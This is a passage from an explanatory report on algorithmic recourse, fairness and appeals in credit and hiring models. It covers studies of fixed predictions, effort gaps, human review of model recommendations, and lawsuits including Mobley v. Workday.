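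Choosing the most accurate model can create fixed predictions. Kothari and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two inputs, whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Of the 42 people to whom both apply, 27 default and 15 repay, so the most accurate rule refuses them all. None of them can become younger or undo an earlier application. The 15 who would have repaid lose out for the same reason as the minority in the earlier lending example, because approving the whole group would add more mistakes than it removed.

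To prove that a prediction is fixed, an auditor has to check every profile the person could reach. The software that Kothari and colleagues built finds one feasible change, adds the resulting profile to a list, excludes that change and searches again until no others remain. It then runs the model on every profile in the list, and if the model rejects them all, the prediction is fixed. If the list is too long to complete and the model has rejected every profile so far, the software gives no answer. The list does not depend on the model, so a lender can build it once and use it to test many candidate models.

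An accurate enough model guarantees recourse to some people. Suppose 1,000 people in the data repaid, and an applicant could reach the profiles of 50 of them. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least one profile within the applicant's reach. The guarantee is weakest for people whose reachable profiles are rare in the data, which probably includes people with unusual files.

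Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) checked three public lending datasets in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. The table groups the people each model rejected by what they would have to change.

| Data | Model | No change works | One feature is enough | Several must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| | Random forest | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
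| | XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
| | Random forest | 28.6% | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| | XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| | Random forest | 0.2% | 93.2% | 6.6% |
| | XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |

These are minimum figures for fixed predictions, because the audit assumed only constraints that apply to everybody. It left out individual constraints, such as caring for a parent, which may prevent someone from working longer hours to earn more.

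Kothari and colleagues report the same shares without recourse for logistic regression and random forests, but 22.3% instead of 53.1% for XGBoost on the home-equity data. The two teams probably trained XGBoost with different settings. The share without recourse evidently depends on the particular model as well as the data, so a lender can reduce it by comparing models. In Kothari and colleagues' tests on the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest both had an AUC of about 0.78, but the share of refused people without recourse was 9 percentage points higher with the random forest.

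Simpler checks can miss most refusals that applicants cannot change. Kothari and colleagues tested a logistic regression model on the home-equity data. When they enforced only basic rules, such as keeping counts whole and letting some features only increase, about 99% of the people the model refused seemed to have recourse. The share fell to 78% when they added rules that link features, such as age rising with account history. DiCE, a program for generating counterfactuals, gave impossible advice to 42% of the people XGBoost refused.

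Even feasible changes can be bizarre. In a boosted-tree model that Cheon and colleagues tested, an applicant using 99% of their available credit would pass if they lowered that to 66%, but not to 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would pass only if they earned at least 581 less. Both patterns are probably accidents of the training data. A developer can prevent the income pattern by requiring that predicted risk never rises with income.

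Cheon and colleagues propose choosing the reasons on a refusal notice by how often changing each feature alone would lead to approval. For the applicant with 6 years of history, 28% of the possible values of card use would lead to approval, so card use scores 0.28. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, SHAP-based lists of four reasons included at least one feature that could have led to approval on its own for 23% of the people refused. The best possible lists would have done so for 41%. They suggest withholding the usual list from people with fixed predictions and alerting the developer or a regulator. An American lender must still give its reasons, but it could add that no change would currently be enough.

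### When one change causes another

The examples so far assume that card use can change without changing anything else. Suppose the lender measures history by the average age of an applicant's accounts, and the woman with one 6-year-old card opens a second card with the same limit. Her card use falls from 50% to 25%, which looks like more than enough. But her average account age falls to 3 years, so her score is 1.2 − 1.25 = −0.05 and the lender refuses again.

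Causal recourse takes these side effects into account by searching over actions instead of final feature values. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines it as finding the set of interventions that takes the least effort and whose combined effects lead to a favourable decision. Side effects can also help. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera give an artificial example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) with two inputs, which we can think of as income and savings. Approval requires income + 5 × savings to reach $225,000, and every extra dollar of income adds 30 cents to savings. Someone with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. A search that ignored the link between income and savings would recommend raising income by $25,000. But because of the link, each extra dollar of income adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, so $10,000 is enough.

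This advice fails if the assumed link is wrong. If the person saves only 10 cents of each extra dollar, $10,000 more income adds $15,000 to the total and the lender still refuses. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues point out in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that researchers usually have to infer the causal model from data and further assumptions. Some methods therefore look for actions that are likely, but not certain, to work.

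### Advice that a new model breaks

Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, but lenders replace their models. Suppose the applicant with 6 years of history spends six months cutting her card use to 28%, as the lender advised. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model, and the new rule requires 4H − 6U to be at least 1. With 6.5 years of history, she now scores 2.6 − 1.68 = 0.92 and still fails. To pass, she would need to cut her card use to about 26.7%.

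The lender could build in a margin and advise 20% from the start. She would then pass under either rule, but the advice would be harder to follow and might discourage people for whom 28% would have been enough. Alternatively, the lender could promise to honour its old rule for six months. This seems fairer, since the lender knows when it plans to retrain and the applicant does not. The promise would be practical for a lender that retrains only occasionally, but expensive if the lender had replaced the old rule because too many people who passed it defaulted.

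In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) say lenders should treat suggested changes as illustrations rather than commitments, because applicants' circumstances and lending policies change. They add that evaluating such advice properly would require data on the same borrowers over time.

Retraining is also unlikely to help people with fixed predictions because, as Kothari and colleagues note, selective labels give the next model no new evidence about them.

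### Can recourse raise default rates?

If many applicants pay down their cards just before applying and run the balances up again afterwards, a low balance becomes a less reliable sign of creditworthiness. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, argue that recourse can harm lenders and borrowers even when the improvements are real. They prove that recourse increases the number of wrong decisions if the model was already as accurate as its inputs allow.

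If 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, the lender is wrong to refuse 10 of them. Recourse moves all 100 just far enough to reach the cut-off, where in this theorem a person is as likely to repay as to default, and the lender accepts them. If their finances have really improved, 50 repay and 50 default, so the lender is now wrong about 50 people. If only their data has changed, 10 repay and 90 default. In experiments on simulated and real data, Fokkema and colleagues found that recourse increased errors in a large majority of cases.

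They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial. But calling it "harmful" is odd when the improvement is real, because 40 more people can now repay. The error count rises because the model could previously reject the applicants with high confidence, and their outcomes are now harder to predict.

Lenders also rarely approve people who are as likely to default as to repay. In the earlier example of a $10,000 loan that earns $1,000 in interest, a lender breaks even when about 91% of borrowers repay. If 100 people really improve to that level, about nine default and the lender breaks even. If they only make their data look better and still have an 80% chance of repaying, the lender loses 20 × $10,000 − 80 × $1,000 = $120,000. Either way, the default rate among its borrowers probably rises, because people at the cut-off default more often than the average borrower. The argument against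 recourse is therefore strong when people only make their data look better, but much weaker when they become more likely to repay.

A lender that expects cosmetic changes can adjust its rule to offset them. If everyone can take 10 points off their card use by paying just before the lender checks, the lender can raise the pass mark from 1 to 1.5. The same people get loans as before, but all of them now have to time their payments. Fokkema and colleagues prove that when changes are purely cosmetic, the lender's best response leaves its error rate the same as it would be without recourse. When the changes are real, a lender that plans for them can make fewer errors.

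The theorem also averages over everyone with the same data, so it can hide benefits to a misjudged minority. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people with gaps in their employment, 300 of whom would repay. Refusing all of them is the most accurate rule if the model has no other information. But suppose 100 of them are seasonal workers, 60 of whom would repay. If those 100 got the model to approve them without changing their finances, the lender's mistakes about them would fall from 60 to 40.

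### Why some groups have to change more

A lender can approve equal shares of men and women and still require larger changes from the women it refuses. Under the rule 4H − 5U ≥ 1, if refused men typically score 0.9 and refused women 0.3, the men have to cut their card use by 2 percentage points to be approved and the women by 14.

Missing data can cause large differences of this kind. Ustun and colleagues trained one logistic regression on 112,500 people and another after removing the 14,380 who were under 35. They set each model's cut-off to approve 10% of people. Without young adults in the training data, the median change that rejected young adults needed to make for approval rose from 14 to 66 percentile points, while the figures for other age groups moved less. Most lenders have some data on young people, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. In separate German data, men and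 women with similar predicted risk also needed to make changes of different sizes, although the model did not use sex.

Making predictions fairer does not reliably fix this, according to *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026). Cavus and Yardimci generated 3,357 counterfactuals across five public datasets, using three search methods and three types of model, and tested three ways of rebalancing the training data. On the home-equity data, reweighting made logistic regression approve equal shares of the good borrowers in both groups. Yet on average across the datasets, reweighting increased the extra distance that disadvantaged groups had to cover from 0.0076 to 0.0121, though both numbers are small on a scale from 0 to 1. Cavus and Yardimci recommend a method that duplicates or drops the records of people near the cut-off, which reduced the gap in how many features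 people had to change. But the rebalancing methods did not differ significantly on that measure.

Differences in the distance gap were significant between search methods (p = 0.014) but not between model types (p = 0.058). This suggests only weakly that the search method matters more than the type of model, because the two p-values are close and a test on five datasets could easily miss an effect of model type.

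The search methods may differ in their results because they choose targets differently. The worst method for disadvantaged groups uses the most similar approved person in the data as the target, and that person may not be very similar if the data contains few people like the applicant. The best method can construct new profiles, and it left almost no gap. The shortest route to approval depends on the model, but a poor search may not find it. A lender can therefore use a better search method to avoid giving some people advice that is needlessly hard to follow, without changing its model.

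The study has other limits. It used at most 50 people per group, and one group in the German data had only 14. One dataset concerns income rather than credit, and in the home-equity data the "unprivileged" group is people whose oldest account is less than 15 years old. The researchers counted any gap that favoured the disadvantaged group as zero, so random variation can look like unfairness. They also found a counterfactual for every refused person, although Kothari and colleagues found that at least 22% of those refused on the home-equity data had no feasible change that would get them approved. Some of the changes the study measured are therefore probably impossible.

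The study uses the distance between feature values as a proxy for the effort needed to change them. But one person may be able to earn $500 more a month by working a few extra shifts, while another with the same feature values may have no way to do so.

### Training a model for equal effort

In July 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed making equal effort part of the training objective:

prediction loss + λ × |average effort of refused women − average effort of refused men|.

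They tested this with logistic regression on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. All the borrowers had received mortgages, so "refused" means the model would have refused them. Even when the model approved equal shares of men and women, the women it refused were further from the cut-off than the men it refused. The two sexes had similar credit scores and default rates, but the women had lower incomes.

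Training for equal effort reduced the gap by more than half when the calculation treated features as independent. Accuracy and expected losses changed little, but interest revenue and risk-adjusted return fell modestly. When the calculation included causal effects, the gap fell by more than 90%, but AUC also fell and losses rose. Risk-adjusted return fell but stayed positive.

Part of the improvement may come from refusing more borrowers. Fang and colleagues suggest that revenue fell in the independent version because the model became stricter and refused some people near the cut-off. Refusing more people can shrink the gap without helping anybody. If 100 refused women need an average effort of 10 and the model refuses another 50 who need an effort of 1, the average for refused women falls to 7.

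The effort scale is also sometimes hard to believe. For one refused applicant with an income of $92,000, the method suggested five plans and rated them almost equally difficult, from 0.1586 to 0.1602. One plan required about $7,000 more income and another required $99,000 more. Smaller changes to the credit score and debt offset some of the difference, but few people would call these plans similarly hard. All five plans also required a co-borrower.

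American lenders would face a legal obstacle too, because the method uses sex during training. Fang and colleagues say borrowers might challenge effort gaps under the effects test, but that test is no longer in Regulation B.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, use a measure that refusing more people cannot improve. It counts only the cost to qualified people:

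social burden = (average cost for the qualified people the model refuses) × (share of qualified people it refuses).

Suppose the average cost is 20 in two groups, but the model refuses 10% of qualified people in one and 30% in the other. Multiplying the cost by the refusal rate gives burdens of 2 and 6, a difference that doesn't appear in the average costs.

The MISOB training method repeatedly gives more weight to qualified people who face a high burden, without using protected attributes. In one test on income data with groups defined by race, the burden on the worst-off group fell from 4.56 to 3.01. The model accepted 52% of qualified people in the worst-off group, up from 27%, and overall accuracy did not fall. But the gap in acceptance rates between groups widened in this test and in all eight others in the main results. A lender that adopted MISOB might therefore look worse to regulators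 who compare approval rates across groups.

Barrainkua and colleagues also report that equalising the acceptance rates of qualified people increased the worst group's burden in eight of those nine tests. In six of them, however, the equalised model accepted almost no qualified people in any group, which weakens this evidence. The evidence that MISOB improves on ordinary training is more convincing, though selective labels would make MISOB hard for a lender to apply.

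### Adapting to the model's mistake

All these calculations take the model's rule as given, so the person has to change to satisfy it. Barrainkua and colleagues object that this puts the burden of the system's errors on the people it misjudges. The driver who sells his red car to get a lower premium is one example. A seasonal worker who always pays his bills might have to take a worse-paid permanent job to get a loan he could already repay.

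Most of the people a model refuses can be good borrowers. In Fang and colleagues' mortgage data, about 93% of borrowers never fell 90 days behind, but the ordinary model classified only about 72% of all borrowers correctly on average. These figures imply that at least four-fifths of the people it would have refused were good borrowers. A real lender would probably choose a cut-off that refuses fewer of them, but in this experiment equal effort mostly means spreading work among people who should not have been refused.

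The best defence of recourse is practical. Someone who needs a loan may prefer to spend three months paying down a credit card rather than six months arguing with a lender, and lower debt is useful whatever the model predicts. The lender often can't tell which refusals were mistakes, so it would overturn only a few decisions on appeal, but it can offer recourse to everyone. This defence works well for card balances, but not for the colour of a car or for a person who can't do anything to change the model's prediction.

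A recourse audit can also show the lender what to change in its model. Using data from 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues found that a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted left people without recourse in some versions of a model. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that people can recover by paying on time. Other versions gave everyone recourse and were almost as accurate.

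If the lender doesn't change the model and applicants adapt to it, the mistake becomes harder to detect. Seasonal workers who take permanent jobs and repay their loans will appear in the next training set as steady employees who repaid. The lender will have more evidence that steady employment predicts repayment, but still no evidence on whether the seasonal workers it refuses would have repaid.

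## Lawsuits, disputes and appeals: what happens when people challenge a decision

A seasonal worker who is refused a loan he would repay can challenge the decision instead of changing jobs to qualify under the model. He can dispute the data, appeal to the firm or sue. Few people do any of these, and those who do are not typical of everyone who is refused, so the results of their challenges don't reliably show how often models are wrong.

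### Disputes over credit files

The best figures on errors in American credit files come from the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 report to Congress on credit report accuracy, which did not rely on people's complaints. The FTC had 1,001 people review their files from the three main bureaus with a trained helper. About 26% found at least one error that could affect their score. After they filed disputes, 21% of all participants had something changed in a file, 13% got a different score, and 5% moved into a risk tier that might get them a cheaper loan.

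About four in five people who filed a dispute got some change, but most changes did not lower their cost of credit. A change is also weak evidence of an error, because a bureau must delete any item it cannot verify in time, even an accurate one. However, when the Commission followed up in 2015 with 121 people whose disputes had not ended entirely in their favour, nearly 70% still thought their file was wrong.

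In *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (2021), the CFPB found that people in majority-Black areas were more than twice as likely as people in majority-white areas to have a dispute flagged on their file, in nearly every type of credit it examined. Younger people and people with low credit scores also had more disputes. These groups may have more errors in their files, or they may have more negative entries to dispute. The flags don't record who was right.

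People can also complain to the CFPB. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that complaints about financial firms from low-income and Black zip codes were 30% less likely to end with the customer getting money back. The gap was small under the Obama administration and grew under the first Trump administration, and differences in complaint quality did not explain it. Outcomes seem to depend on how firms expect the regulator to react as well as on the merits of the complaint.

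Outcomes can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The three main credit bureaus reported giving relief in nearly 25% of the complaints the CFPB tracked in 2019 and in less than 2% in 2021. Credit files are very unlikely to have become that much more accurate in two years. The bureaus had begun closing many complaints that they suspected came from credit-repair firms.

All these figures concern the data. Lenders do not regularly publish how many refused applicants ask for reconsideration or how many succeed, so there is no comparable figure for appeals against the model's judgment.

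### Health insurance: a high success rate among very few appeals

Health insurers have to report more. Their decisions are about whether to pay for treatment, not what premium to charge, and many denials come from simple rules or missing paperwork rather than a predictive model. But their figures show clearly what we can and cannot learn from appeals.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that insurers selling through HealthCare.gov denied 73 million in-network claims, or 19%. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 44% of those they reconsidered. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public programme for older Americans, KFF found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7%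 of these denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, 117 led to an appeal and about 96 of those appeals succeeded. That success rate, about four in five, can't be applied to all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, when a lot of money is at stake, or when a doctor's office is willing to do the paperwork. Nobody appealed the other 883 denials, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all of those were correct, to 97.9%, if all were wrong.

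Narrowing that range requires a random sample of denials. In 2022, reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of 250 requests for advance approval that 15 large insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. They concluded that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. That overall error rate is compatible with an 82% reversal rate on appeal. If both figures described the same denials, only about 4% of the denials that nobody appealed would have been wrong.

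That last figure is only a rough guide, because the years and standards differ. The reviewers judged each request on the file the insurer had, whereas a patient who appeals can add a missing scan or a specialist's letter. A reversal may therefore mean that the insurer lacked information the first time. The same could be true of a lender that reverses a rejection after seeing an applicant's rent receipts.

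The people who appeal may also differ from those most often denied. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) found in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* that patients with household incomes below $30,000 had 43% higher odds of a denial than those with at least $100,000. Poorer patients also seem likely to appeal less, given the time an appeal takes. If they do, wrongful denials could be more common among them than appeals or an overall sample would suggest.

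### What rejected job applicants do

Hiring has no equivalent statistics. An applicant can write to the employer, request a different process where the law provides for one, complain to a regulator or sue. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years (see the section on hiring audits). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, received 88,531 new charges in its 2024 financial year, but most concerned people who already had a job. Plaintiffs suing the software company Workday say its recruiting system received more than 356 million applications in 2024, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in an article on the Black applicants among them.

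Federal complaints have also become less useful for challenging models. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, though complainants can still go to court at their own expense. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo went further and argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts the main employment discrimination statute. A memo cannot repeal the 1991 provision that wrote disparate impact into that statute, but applicants can expect little help from federal agencies.

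Background reports are easier to challenge because people can see what is in them. *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a woman alleges that a report by HR-Revolution listed the same criminal charges twice and that she was told to leave the same day.

### Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview with help from a simulated AI system. Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the system favoured one group, they favoured it too, and when the bias was severe they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

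Experience alone does not seem to keep reviewers from following a discriminatory system. In a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending decisions, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow a system that discriminated by sex as one designed to be fair (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Reviewers who see one recommendation at a time are unlikely to notice a pattern across hundreds.

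The most encouraging result comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score for each call and a software fault made some scores wrong for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information, including the call itself and the family's records. An underwriter who receives six years of rent receipts is closer to that position than a recruiter who reads the same CV as the model and has much less to go on.

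Reviewers can also overrule a model too often. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who overruled its recommendations more often made hires who left sooner. If those managers had mostly been correcting the test's mistakes, their hires should have stayed longer, though length of stay is only one measure of a good hire.

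These findings are less discouraging for appeals than for routine review. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. Reviewing everyone corrects 60 mistakes and creates 90 new ones. Now suppose only 50 people appeal, 30 of whom were wrongly refused. The same reviewer corrects 18 mistakes and creates two, but the other 70 wrongly refused people never appeal. People know their own finances and work, so their appeals can direct the reviewer to the doubtful cases, provided they know that a model was involved and roughly why it refused them.

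None of these studies tested appeals directly. An experiment could randomly send the same complaint to reviewers who see the model's score and to reviewers who don't, and compare how often each group reverses a decision known to be wrong.

### Mobley v. Workday: from one applicant to 15,000

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, in a major American case over hiring models. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which his lawyers say could indicate his race. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers decide whom to reject.

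Most early rulings were about whether Mobley could sue a software supplier at all. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, according to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. In 2024 she rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated advancing and rejecting candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so Mobley's case has since depended on disparate impact.

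On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must join individually. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI processed their application, produced a result other than a recommendation to hire, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

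Lin's order required only plausible allegations that the members had been subject to the same policy, a standard that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". She did not find that the tools harmed older applicants. She decided that members can seek a change in the software without proving they were qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect damages.

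Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its platform in the period and that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the definition would exclude many of them, and that the scale of the alleged discrimination is no reason to keep people from learning about the case. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

She also said that if Workday's software only applies criteria that an employer chose, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. A supplier becomes a possible defendant when its own model contributes to the hiring decision.

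### The 2026 rulings

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, but she dismissed some California claims and one woman's disability claim while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, HR Dive reported. The plaintiffs amended the complaint, and on 22 June she let those claims proceed.

The California claims matter because they could cover people who have never been to the state. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools from its headquarters there, and Lin held that this was a sufficient connection, even for people outside California applying for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct under California law, so the plaintiffs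 do not first have to show that each employer broke the law.

Of these lawsuits, the disability claim comes closest to alleging a shortcut. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that fit treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example. A gap could predict poor performance for most applicants but not for someone who stopped work for chemotherapy and has recovered. Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This does not answer the claim, because a gap between jobs is a permitted input. Lin ruled only that Hughes could bring the claim, and nobody has shown publicly that Workday's tools use gaps in this way.

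Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She also struck out, on procedural grounds, a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify class actions, which include everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. If she agreed, the 15,000 members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

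### What discovery has shown about Workday's tools

Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, has revealed some of what Workday's tools do but very little about whom they reject. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills it extracts from the job advertisement and the application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday's customers can switch it on or off. Workday acquired two other tools, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one.

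The complaint also concerns a connector to pymetrics, the game-based screening company whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied. It alleges that pymetrics trains only on an employer's current staff and so reproduces that workforce. Workday said in court that the connector merely gives employers access to other companies' AI, but it had introduced no evidence on this point when Lin ruled in 2025.

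These differences matter because a fault in one tool isn't evidence of a fault in the others. A model trained on a mostly young workforce could learn that good candidates resemble current staff. A skills matcher could instead miss an older applicant's experience because he describes it in dated terms. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that most of the court's opinion refers to Workday's "AI recommendation system" without defining it. That description was enough to let people join the case, but plaintiffs will need more detail to prove what caused a disparity.

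On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because lawyers had selected the data and Workday used the tests to get legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs what the tests found. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies run their bias tests through lawyers too. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but it makes the most informative evidence about a model especially hard for plaintiffs to get.

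The magistrate also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. In 2025 Lin had thought Workday could probably get the data she needed to notify people, because a clause in its contracts let it access customers' data under a court order. The magistrate held that this clause did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday could not demand the data whenever it liked. Some of the employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs won access to the workforce reports that Workday files with the government about its own staff, because Workday uses the same tools itself.

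According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its November filings that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all. The company adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. These are serious gaps in both the plaintiffs' case and the available data, but they are not evidence that the tools treat older applicants fairly.

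Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference that the AI caused a rejection, but it cannot show that the AI has no effect, because most applications fail at either kind of employer. It would be useful to compare how often older and younger applicants advance at each kind.

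### Why disparate impact is hard to prove from outside

A hundred rejections in a row can seem like stronger evidence of a common cause than they are. Workday's 356 million applications in 2024 led to about 27 million offers, or 7.6%. If every application had that chance independently, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But applicants differ, and those who get offers usually stop applying. Someone with a 2% chance per application has about a 13% chance of 100 straight failures. Even when a long run of failures does have a common cause, it could be a shared model, a weak CV or human prejudice against older people.

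To establish disparate impact, a plaintiff has to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity for a protected group. Mobley can see his own rejections, but he also needs other applicants' ages, races and scores, and records of what each employer did with the scores. The employers hold some of this data, which Workday hosts, but some may not exist because employers often do not record age.

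Applicants can occasionally test for discrimination themselves. The EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup after a woman who had been rejected applied again with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. The company's software had been rejecting women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023. Changing the date of birth exposed the software's fixed age limit, but it would not expose a model that had learned to mark down career gaps or old job titles.

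The two sides are also fighting over group certification partly because pooling applicants makes a disparity easier to prove. Suppose a tool advances 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants. At one employer with 1,000 majority and 40 minority applicants, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the plaintiffs could not prove a disparity. Across 20 such employers, with 20,000 majority and 800 minority applicants, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a million. Workday argues that its role can be judged only job by job, because each employer configures the tools and makes the decisions. If the court agrees, most disparities affecting small groups will be too uncertain to prove, even if they are real.

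Workday's argument still has some merit, because pooling results across employers can also mislead. Bommasani and colleagues found that opposite gaps at different employers can cancel out. A gap at a few large employers could also make a tool look harmful everywhere. The best evidence would compare applicants for the same job and then combine the results across employers, but the plaintiffs have failed to get the records this requires.

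Even with perfect data, people would find harm only to the groups they thought to compare. If a model misjudged seasonal workers of every race and age at the same rate, those workers would have no disparate-impact claim, because the law does not protect seasonal workers as a group.

### Eightfold: suing for the file

A suit against the hiring software company Eightfold AI avoids most of these problems because it does not allege discrimination. Erin Kistler and another applicant sued in California in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each one fits a job. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, so applicants should be able to see and dispute their reports before an employer rejects them. Eightfold denies wrongdoing and says it relies on information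 that candidates or its customers provide.

The plaintiffs need to show only that the scores count as reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act or its California equivalent, not that the scores are wrong or worse for any group. Whether the scores count as reports was still an open question in October 2026, according to Mills. A 2024 CFPB circular supported the plaintiffs' reading, but the agency has withdrawn it, so they have to make the argument without it.

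A win would help applicants whose profiles contain errors, such as a wrong job title or someone else's work history. It would help less if the profile is accurate but the score is too low, because these dispute rights are designed to correct factual errors. It would also not show how other applicants fared. But thousands of people could pool copies of their own scores, which might supply some of the evidence that Mobley lacks.

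### State Farm: a survey in place of the model

In December 2022 Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm over its handling of her claim for hail damage. Her lawyers allege that the insurer uses machine learning to flag claims as possible fraud for extra scrutiny, and that the software flags more claims from Black customers. If so, a likely cause is biased labels, because a model trained on past investigations learns to predict whom investigators suspected, which may differ from who committed fraud.

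The lawyers had no access to the model, so they relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to have to submit extra paperwork, and white customers were almost a third more likely to have their claims settled within a month. The survey is decent evidence that the two groups had different experiences, though only about 150 respondents were Black. It cannot show whether the differences came from an algorithm, human claims handlers, or the type and size of the claims.

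In September 2023 the judge let one disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed and dismissed the others. She found it plausible that the software caused the differences, a finding that requires no evidence from inside the company at that stage. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how State Farm's model works or whether it is less accurate for Black customers. Testing whether accuracy differs would require comparing how often flagged claims from each group turned out to be fraudulent, and checking a sample of unflagged claims.

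### Health insurers and the 90% figure

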